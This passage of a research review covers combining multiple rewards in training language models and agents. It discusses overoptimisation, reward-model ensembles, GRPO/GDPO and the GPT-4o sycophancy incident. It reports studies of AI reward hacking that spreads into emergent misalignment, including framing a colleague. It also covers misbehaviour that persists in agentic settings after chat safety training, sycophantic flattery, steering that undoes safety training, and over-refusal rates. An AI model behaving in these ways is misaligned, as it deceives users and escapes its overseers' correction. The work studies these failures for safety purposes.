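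Targeting two harms at once weakened the effect on each. When the researchers targeted deception, physical harm and non-physical harm separately at $\alpha=0.5$, the scores were 79, 85 and 89. When they targeted these harms in pairs, the scores ranged from 88 to 100. This is partly because, under the formula, two classifiers split the half of the control that one would otherwise have, so each gets a quarter.

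Mujtaba and colleagues also used steering to make the agents with an artificial conscience more harmful. At $\alpha=0.8$, killing rose from 102 to 163 and deception from 98 to 162, roughly matching or exceeding the levels in agents trained only for points. The networks trained with the penalty had not changed. Whoever controls a signal added during play can therefore undo much of what an earlier reward taught, even without access to the agent's training.

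## Language models trained on several rewards at once

Developers of language models combine reward models for two purposes. One is to reduce error. If several models estimate the same thing, such as which reply people would prefer, combining them should make their errors cancel. The other purpose is to strike a balance when separate models score different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply's helpfulness and harmlessness scores can differ and both be accurate, whereas two conflicting estimates of the same preference can't both be right.

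### Five estimates of one preference

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation can lead a policy to systematically exploit even small flaws in a reward model. The policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its replies falls. Researchers call this form of reward hacking *overoptimisation*.

Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of many replies, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model picks the better reply in each pair, smaller reward models learn from its picks, and a policy is trained against one of them. The gold model's scores then show whether the policy has really improved.

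Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this set-up to test whether a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*, is harder to exploit than a single model. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each ensemble had five models of 44 million parameters, trained on the same data and differing only in the random seed. The seed set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Because human raters often disagree, they also repeated the experiments with a quarter of the gold model's picks reversed.

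They tried three ways of combining five scores into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises replies that the models disagree about. Suppose four models give a reply 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0. A second reply that all five models score at 1.5 gets 1.5 under every rule. The mean therefore ranks the first reply higher because of one model's mistake, while the other two rules rank it lower.

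The 1.4-billion-parameter policy was optimised in two ways. One was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy wrote up to 12,500 replies to a prompt and the ensemble picked one. Here the two cautious rules never led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, ensembles ended with gold scores about 30 per cent higher than those of single models, and with noisy labels about 75 per cent higher. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so the absence of overoptimisation is more informative.

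Coste and colleagues also trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this larger penalty restricted the policy enough to lower its quality considerably. Ensembles still performed better when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

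### Errors that every member shares

Taking the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model in the ensemble doesn't overrate the reply. But if all five models score a bad reply at 6, the mean and the lowest score are both 6 and the variance is zero. Models that share their data, labels and pretrained network can easily make the same mistake. For example, if raters tend to prefer long replies, training another model with a new random seed won't remove that bias.

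The gold-model experiments can't show how serious this is. The reversed labels were random, so they didn't bias all the models in the same way, and the model that supplied the labels also judged the final policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that labels may also fail to match what people want, a source of overoptimisation that its set-up leaves out. For instance, raters may choose replies that only appear to match their intent. The models in an ensemble trained on such labels would all make the same errors.

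*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a single reward model to be cautious without relying on disagreement between models. A policy generates replies, and the reward model learns to lower the scores of the highest-rated ones while still fitting the human comparisons. This could correct an overestimate that all members of an ensemble share, but not if raters preferred the overrated replies, because the model must still fit their choices.

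Reward models that estimate the same preference can also legitimately disagree, because a prompt may not settle what the user wants. Suppose half the people who send a prompt want reply A and the other half want reply B. Always giving A satisfies half of them, and so does picking at random, so training on the average reward does not favor varied replies. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that draws several replies and counts only the best one for each possible reward. With two draws, always giving A still scores 0.5, while choosing A or B at random scores 0.75, since each user has a three-in-four chance of seeing the reply they want.

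GX-Chen and colleagues proved that when each possible reward has exactly one correct reply, different for each reward, and the rewards are equally likely, the unique best policy gives every correct reply equally often. Their objective can also change whether a compromise reply is better than a random choice. Suppose each user values either reply A or reply B at 1 and the other at 0. A compromise worth 0.7 to everyone scores higher on average than choosing A or B at random if users see one reply, but lower if they see the better of two random choices.

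### Where each component stops tracking quality

When reward models score different qualities, each can fail at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, a small, early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched a human's, allowing for synonyms. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the human's, such as asking a question or giving information. To judge quality independently, the researchers averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

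Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. As the reward increased, text quality rose up to a score they call the *proxy point*, then fell.

Moskovitz and colleagues studied a pair of rewards that were correlated, so pursuing one also moved the other. They plotted quality against both scores and fitted a surface to the results. The surface's peak was not at the proxy points found for each reward separately, and policies that aimed for the joint peak did better than policies that aimed for the separate points. The researchers attribute the shift to correlation, but they studied only this pair and didn't vary how strongly the two rewards were correlated, so their results can't be used to predict the size of the shift for another pair. The peak was also estimated from the fitted surface, and no single run had reached it.

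Training on a weighted sum does not stop each reward at its proxy point, because more of any reward always raises the total. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore changed the objective, and their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. During training, the weight on a reward rises while its score is too low and falls while its score is too high. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. Dai and colleagues used a similar adjustable weight to limit harm, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues used it to limit the rewards themselves, because high values no longer indicate better output.

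This method beat training on a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers allowed ten runs to tune the fixed weights, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. It also stayed more stable when they trained three times as long. A variant that required each reward only to reach its proxy point did nearly as well, but its intent score kept rising past the target. Setting the targets 10 per cent too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10 per cent too high caused overoptimisation again.

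All this requires some access to true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues could search for the targets within a single run about twice the usual length, but the search still had to query the quality measure repeatedly. If people were the judges, each query would require new ratings. The study also used only two rewards, and the region of workable targets was small enough that the search could have started near a good answer by luck.

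### Rewarding replies that are good on both counts

A cheaper way to limit excessive scores is to transform each reward before adding it. The *log-sigmoid* transformation compares a reply's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an ordinary, acceptable reply to the same prompt:

$$u = \ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the reply to the ordinary one. If $p_1$ is that probability for helpfulness and $p_2$ for harmlessness, adding the transformed rewards gives

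$$u_1+u_2=\ln p_1+\ln p_2=\ln(p_1p_2)$$

If the two judgements are independent, $p_1p_2$ is the probability that the reply beats the ordinary one on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other, because neither probability can exceed 1.

In the earlier example with three policies, a plain sum can never select the policy that scores (4, 4) over both extremes, (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the ordinary reply scores 0 on both scales, each extreme has a probability of about 0.5 of being better than it on both, while (4, 4) has a probability of 0.96. The transformed total is −0.69 for each extreme and −0.04 for (4, 4), so the transformed sum selects (4, 4).

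The transformation also makes training focus mainly on raising whichever scores are currently low. When a reward is far below that of the ordinary reply, each point gained adds almost a full point to the transformed value. Raising a reward from 0 to 2 adds 0.57, but raising it from 2 to 6 adds only 0.12. Pushing a good score into the range where the reward model is least reliable therefore adds little.

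Requiring both scores to be high doesn't help against a bad reply that both models overrate. The (9, 9) shortcut described earlier, which sounds thorough and cautious but contains nothing usable, still has the highest transformed total, although its lead over the (4, 4) compromise falls from 10 to 0.036. With a KL coefficient of 1, ideal training on the plain sum would multiply the odds of the shortcut over the compromise by about 22,000, while training on the transformed sum would multiply them by 1.04. With a coefficient of 0.001, the transformed sum would also strongly favor the shortcut. The protection therefore depends on the KL penalty and on a sensible choice of ordinary reply, which determines what counts as good enough.

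### A training signal that loses information

Training can lose some of the information in even a well-chosen sum of rewards. Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the policy write a group of replies to each prompt. It takes each reply's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, the reply's *advantage*, determines how strongly training makes that reply more or less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and apply this calculation to the totals.

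Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a fault in this procedure. Suppose the policy writes two replies and there are two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first reply fails both tests and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second reply passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference:

| Totals of the two replies | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
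|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO thus reinforces a reply that passes one test exactly as much as a reply that passes both. Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately within the group before adding them together. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

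GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues also describe three replies, each with a total reward of 1, where the first two pass only one test and the third passes only the other. GRPO gives this group no signal, and they write that GDPO gives it non-zero advantages. GDPO does so for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites. With equal weights they add up to zero, so the policy still learns nothing from the group.

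Normalising each reward separately largely solves the problem of units, since multiplying one reward by 10 no longer changes anything. But the policy then no longer maximises a fixed weighted sum. If one reply in a group of 16 fails a test, its advantage on that test is −3.75, but if half the group fails, each failing reply gets −0.97. The balance between two rewards therefore changes from prompt to prompt, depending on how rare success or failure is for each reward, and forecasts based on fixed weights become less reliable.

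In practice, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the output had the right format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is a simpler fix that also distinguishes the two groups in the table, but models trained that way never learned the format.

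*APE* (2026) trains a model to improve prompts for image generators and uses GDPO when there are several rewards. *ORPG* (2026) cites another variant, GD²PO, designed for conflicting rewards.

### When changing the weights changes little

Liu and colleagues also tested how well a developer can predict the effect of a reward's weight. They trained models on competition math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems. With both training methods, the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

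A developer who cares more about correctness would lower the weight on length. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

Giving the length reward only to responses that were also correct worked better. This is a strict version of the logical "and" that the log-sigmoid approximates. The table shows the results on AIME with all weights equal to 1.

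| Training | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, GRPO and GDPO both made the model less accurate than before, though the drop was smaller with GDPO. The conditional reward with GDPO was the only combination that improved both accuracy and length. With this combination, lowering the weight on length steadily produced more long responses, as expected. However, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on several of the easier mathematics tests.

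Adding a third reward also lowered performance on one of the others. For programming problems, Liu and colleagues rewarded code that passed tests, code that was both short and correct, and code that ran without errors. On one of the four test sets, adding the reward for error-free code under GDPO reduced the share of buggy programs from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent, but the average share of tests passed fell from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent.

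### Updates that pull in different directions

A weighted sum can also go wrong in a single training step. For example, in a network with only two parameters, helpfulness might improve fastest in the direction (3, 1) and harmlessness in the direction (−1, 1). Each objective's gain from a small step is proportional to the dot product of the step and that objective's direction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined step is (2.2, 1), which improves helpfulness by 3 × 2.2 + 1 × 1 = 7.6 units but worsens harmlessness by 1.2 units. A step of (0, 1) would improve both by 1 unit.

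Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent. It searches near the weighted step for the step that makes the smallest improvement across the objectives as large as possible. If the search can move away from the weighted step by up to 40 per cent of that step's length, the best step in the example is about (1.52, 1.68), which improves helpfulness by 6.2 and harmlessness by 0.2.

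The original method can overcorrect in favour of an objective that the developer considers unimportant. Chen and colleagues therefore cap each objective's contribution to the correction at the weight the developer gave it. They proved that any point where training settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted sum. In theory, then, any advantage over the weighted sum has to come from which stationary point training reaches and how quickly.

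They tested this on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using *direct preference optimisation* instead of reward models. This method trains the policy itself on pairs of replies, raising the log-ratio of the preferred reply above that of the other. In one task, the objectives were good summaries and short ones. These objectives ranked the summaries in opposite orders in 60 per cent of almost 93,000 pairs, because people preferred the longer summary. With unequal weights, ordinary weighted training generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, whereas the corrected steps improved both.

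The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less clear. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare replies from their models with replies from two rival methods, and told it to put harmlessness first. Their win rate was below 50 per cent in 6 of 24 comparisons. All six involved two of the four models, at settings that gave helpfulness half the weight or less. They explain that their method gives up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness, which the judge would penalise under those instructions. This is plausible, but it also means the win rates can't show which method balanced the two goals better.

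### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

A developer can avoid adding rewards together by training one reward model on both kinds of human judgement, as Bai and colleagues did. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined what such a model learns. They trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' data, some only on the helpfulness comparisons, some only on the harmlessness comparisons and some on both. They used six small base models and three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models. The table shows how often each type preferred the correct reply on a selection of tests.

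| The correct reply | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refuses an unsafe request (XSTest) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Answers a safe request that looks unsafe (XSTest) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Is the better answer to an ordinary request (AlpacaEval, hard set) | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Follows the instruction, unlike a more appealing rival (LLMBar, "neighbour" set) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

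Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that models trained on both objectives often do worse than models trained on only one, and that the objectives interfere with each other. The drop in performance is severe on dangerous requests. A policy trained on this reward would have an incentive to comply with many requests that the harmlessness model favors refusing.

But a mixed model can score below the best specialist on each test and still be more useful. The harmlessness model almost always scores a refusal higher, so it does well only where refusing is correct. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, the specialists score 52 and 51 per cent, and the mixed model scores 75. Of the three, only the mixed model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar, which developers need it to do.

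The last row is harder to interpret. Each test pairs a correct answer with one that looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to such deception. However, the harmlessness-trained model also picked the worse answer to ordinary requests about 84 per cent of the time. A model that rejects helpful-looking answers would do well on these tests. If that explains the harmlessness-trained model's score, the mixed model's score of 21 per cent doesn't reflect the loss of a real skill.

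Even when the mixed model chose correctly, it scored the better and worse replies closer to zero than the specialists did. This also affects the policy, because the KL penalty has more influence when the difference in reward is small.

The researchers then looked for the source of the tension inside the networks. They identified the neurons in each specialist that were most active on its own kind of data. About half of these were common to both specialists, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and by 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. However, an overlap of that size makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others, which may explain part of the difference.

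To find out what the shared neurons do, Tanwar and Atanasova copied their activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both transplants moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.50, against +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two objectives do seem to use the same neurons in incompatible ways on those tests. On helpfulness tests the average was only −0.04, close to no pattern. The evidence for an internal conflict is therefore limited to one kind of test, and it concerns a model that judges replies. A policy trained on those judgements is a separate network and might learn a single rule from them.

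### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of combined rewards in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

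Adding a reward can weaken an existing, unchanged one because a shift in their relative weights can change which reply scores highest. This happened in the serial-killer example. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or scores, so outsiders can't tell how closely the rewards were balanced.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small number of users. No evaluation used in deployment decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and decided to release the model.

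The user trial was a weak check because it shared an error with the reward, just as an ensemble of reward models trained on the same labels shares errors. OpenAI describes such trials as measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win thumbs-ups should do well in such a trial whether it has become more useful or merely more flattering.

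On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block future launches even when user trials looked good.

Other developers face the same difficulty with ratings. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes training a language model on likes, dislikes and clicks, and warns that updates that favour user preferences can conflict with updates that favour accuracy. The method keeps the rewards separate during updates and corrects the feedback for exposure, since people can react only to what a system has shown them. That correction wouldn't remove users' taste for flattery from the feedback, because they express it in their reactions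 to replies they did see.

OpenAI published its explanation of the GPT-4o failure a week after the release, without the comparison runs needed to separate the causes. Separating the effects of the three changes it names would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes, all tested for sycophancy. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its release tests didn't measure sycophancy. The user ratings alone might therefore have produced a flattering model that passed every test, which would be ordinary reward hacking of a single signal. The failure would count as misalignment by composition only if the model had stayed acceptable under each reward separately, and OpenAI has published nothing that settles whether it did.

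## Language models given a second reward after the first

Developers usually train a language model in stages, so each new reward acts on a model that earlier rewards have shaped. The GPT-4o update combined its changes all at once, but a model could instead learn to write code that passes tests and then learn to hold conversations people like. The second stage may change the habits the model picked up while coding.

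The later training might *replace* a habit, leaving nothing of it. It might *suppress* the habit, so that the network can still produce the behaviour but doesn't. Or it might *confine* the habit, so that it disappears in conversation but continues elsewhere. Testing the model in conversation can't distinguish these cases, because the habit is absent there in all three. A tester can detect confinement by trying other situations, especially ones that resemble the earlier training. One way to distinguish suppression from replacement, which is harder, is to retrain the model on the old task and count the steps. If a habit returns in ten steps when a fresh model needs a thousand, most of it was still there.

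### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found evidence of suppression when they fine-tuned models, meaning they trained already trained models further, on artificial tasks defined step by step. Fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a minimal change on top, which they called a "wrapper", that made an intact ability look altered. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task that needed the hidden ability, the ability returned after only a few training steps. They warned that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose.

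More recent work has mostly looked at behaviour confined to particular cues or topics. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a certain cue appeared, and the behaviour survived later supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that broad misbehaviour and misbehaviour limited to one topic correspond to distinct patterns in a model's internal activity, which may explain why a remedy can remove one and leave the other.

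### What two ideal stages would do

The formula for ideal KL-penalised training shows what to expect if nothing goes wrong. Take the serial-killer question again, and suppose the reference model answers it half the time and refuses it half the time. The developer trains on helpfulness first, with a penalty coefficient of 1. The full answer scores 3 points more than the refusal, so its odds become $e^3$ to 1 and the model answers 95 per cent of the time. The developer then trains on harmlessness, which scores the refusal 5 points higher. The result depends on which model the KL penalty now refers to:

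- If it refers to the model that came out of the helpfulness training, the odds of answering become $e^{3-5}$, and the model answers 12 per cent of the time. Training on the sum of the two rewards gives the same result, and so does training on them in the opposite order.
- If it refers to the original model, the odds become $e^{-5}$, and the model answers 0.7 per cent of the time. On this question, the helpfulness training leaves no trace.
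- Without a penalty, the best policy always refuses. Helpfulness can affect the choice only between replies that the harmlessness reward scores equally.

All of this applies only to prompts in the harmlessness training. Suppose the same request can also appear as a step in a coding task, and the harmlessness training contains no coding tasks. Then neither the new reward nor the penalty applies to that version of the request, so the ideal model still complies 95 per cent of the time.

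Ideal training treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change made in one situation spreads to others. Experiments are needed to determine how far such changes spread and whether the order of training makes no difference in practice.

### Reward hacking followed by chat training

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied one such case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train language models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where a model could also earn the reward with a hack instead of a real solution. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They explain that models learned about the hacks either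 from the prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts and news articles. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the attempts that earned the reward, including the hacks.

The models that learned to hack also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. The synthetic documents alone did not have this effect in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that the hacking caused it.

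MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a common kind of second reward, safety training from human feedback on chat-style prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-style tests. On agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of only replying, up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained, though less remained on some evaluations. The agentic tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A developer who tested only conversation would have missed the remaining misalignment.

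This is confinement, since the misbehaviour appeared in agentic tasks without any retraining. It isn't misalignment by composition, because the coding reward produced the misbehaviour by itself and the human feedback only failed to remove all of it.

Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on coding problems with three exploitable flaws. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them, even though the prompt also asked them not to. The broader misalignment was much less consistent. In a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, trained on synthetic documents and then on coding, did so in 65 per cent of trials in one run and 39 per cent in a second run with a different random seed. The largest model's misalignment increased little when the prompt described the hacks. In two of the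 four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment.

The Olmo run that framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of a standard set of open-ended questions, so misbehaviour can be concentrated in certain situations before anyone adds a second reward. Golechha and colleagues tested most of their models right after hacking peaked, so their results are evidence about how the coding reward causes misalignment, not about how well chat training removes it.

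### Why the chat training stopped short

Human feedback on chat prompts trains a model based on its behavior in chats. Under a method such as GRPO, replies that all score equally well provide no training signal. Once the model stops misbehaving in chats, the training has nothing left to correct, even if the model still misbehaves elsewhere.

But if a single tendency causes all the misbehaviour, some of the improvement in chats should carry over to agentic tasks. A model might misbehave in 20 per cent of chats and 50 per cent of agentic tasks. Reducing the chat rate to 0.1 per cent divides the odds of misbehaviour by about 250, and the same change in odds would reduce the agentic rate to about 0.4 per cent. If 70 per cent of the agentic misbehaviour remains instead, the rate is 35 per cent. A gap this wide suggests either that the model's tendencies in the two situations were largely separate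 to begin with, or that the chat training taught the network to treat the situations differently.

Dubiński and colleagues studied a milder case using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. They first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest chats. They tested it with eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" After 10,000 chats, almost none of its answers were misaligned. When they told it to write its answer as a Python string in a code template, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, but still only 0.41 per cent. GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers.

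Little misalignment remained after the chats. In earlier experiments with GPT-4o and the same kind of code, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, or 65 per cent when the prompt evoked coding. A coding cue multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about seven before the chats and by about ten after them. The comparison is rough, since the coding prompts may not match. But it fits the explanation that Dubiński and colleagues prefer, in which fine-tuning produces a general tendency towards misalignment and a separate one tied to context. The chats seem to have reduced the general tendency several hundredfold without weakening the effect of the cue.

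Mixing the code and the chats in one training set gave a worse result than putting the chats last. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of the time with the code template. GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2 per cent of the time with the template. Perhaps this is because a network trained on both kinds of data together can fit both from the start by behaving differently when a prompt looks like code. However, Dubiński and colleagues did not design the two experiments to test order, and the amounts of data may not be comparable.

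Even the proportions of the mix predicted behaviour on individual questions poorly. Averaged over all eight questions, misalignment under the code template rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell as the researchers added more. This pattern appeared again when they trained six models at each of three proportions.

### Changing the first stage or widening the second

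One remedy is to keep the earlier training from causing wider misbehaviour. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model in its training prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed on this coding task. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and that Anthropic had started to use it in training Claude. Their explanation is that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with being a bad agent generally, and that if the prompt permits the hack, using it no longer implies bad character, so rewarding it doesn't strengthen the association.

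The remedy works less well when the model learns from outputs it didn't produce under the same prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added the permission to recorded hacking episodes and trained the model to imitate them, but this did not prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tests. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they used that prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6 per cent of answers were misaligned if the model had learned from its own outputs, and 21.6 per cent if it had learned from another model's.

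Inoculation can also confine a behaviour to certain prompts. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to identify itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers to a question about its name. Training with an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters mostly prevented this, but repeating the prompt at test time raised the figure to nearly 100 per cent. Some models also identified themselves as Hitler when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A developer who didn't know the training data would have been unlikely to guess these cues.

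Another remedy is to extend the later training to the situations it missed. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) supports this with a case in which the later training itself causes the problem. Behaviour that is right in one context can be wrong in another: an assistant should tell people what a public official earns, for instance, but not what their neighbour earns. In tests on gender equality, privacy and physical safety, training on examples that were all appropriate in their own context produced misaligned behaviour in other contexts. A developer would not have found the problem by inspecting the examples, and general alignment tests didn't detect it either. Adding general alignment data did little to reduce the misalignment, but data aimed at the affected area reduced it substantially, as did showing the model good examples in the prompt.

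### When later stages preserve earlier gains

Other developers have trained models on one reward after another with little damage. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with models trained by imitation, then applied five kinds of reward in turn: human preferences, exact instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair. The table shows the scores of their 8-billion-parameter model, which can either reason at length or answer immediately.

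| Test | After imitation | After preference reward | After instruction reward | After the remaining rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (ArenaHard) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |

Three further stages of training barely reduced the model's performance in conversation or instruction following, except for the fall of almost 21 points in instruction following after the preference reward. Wang and colleagues attribute that fall to a combination of overlapping prompts and conflicting rewards. The preference training used prompts similar to those in the instruction test, and the qualities the reward model favoured sometimes clashed with strict constraints, such as a word limit. The later recovery doesn't show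 whether the ability had been lost or only suppressed, because it came from hundreds or thousands of steps of training on instruction following itself.

They kept overlap low elsewhere, for example by removing mathematics problems from the preference training. In an early experiment that left them in, the model scored 2 per cent lower on AIME. When two stages use similar prompts, the later reward can correct the earlier one's faults but also undo its gains. Anthropic's chat training overlapped too little with agentic tasks to fix the model's behaviour on them.

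Low overlap doesn't prevent all transfer. Wang and colleagues applied the instruction reward to this model only when it answered without reasoning first, yet its instruction following in the reasoning mode reached 85.3. For models that always reason, they carried part of the earlier reward into the later stage. A checker for exact instructions, such as a 300-word limit, would give full marks to a bad summary that met the limit. They therefore gave zero to replies that broke the instructions, and gave the others 1 point plus a preference score mapped to between 0 and 1. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 37.8 points in instruction following and lost 3.6 in conversation.

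None of these stages used a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a reason why reinforcement learning can do without one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and then tested older abilities such as general knowledge and programming. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while imitation lowered them considerably.

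To find out why, they took a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Suppose that for one image of an even digit, the network initially assigns a probability of 30 per cent to "4", 10 per cent to "8" and 60 per cent to the odd digits combined. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct labels it already produces, and can end with "4" at 75 per cent and "8" at 25 per cent. Training it to imitate a teacher that always labels the image "8" ends with "8" at 100 per cent. Both policies are always right, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the initial policy and the second has one of 2.30.

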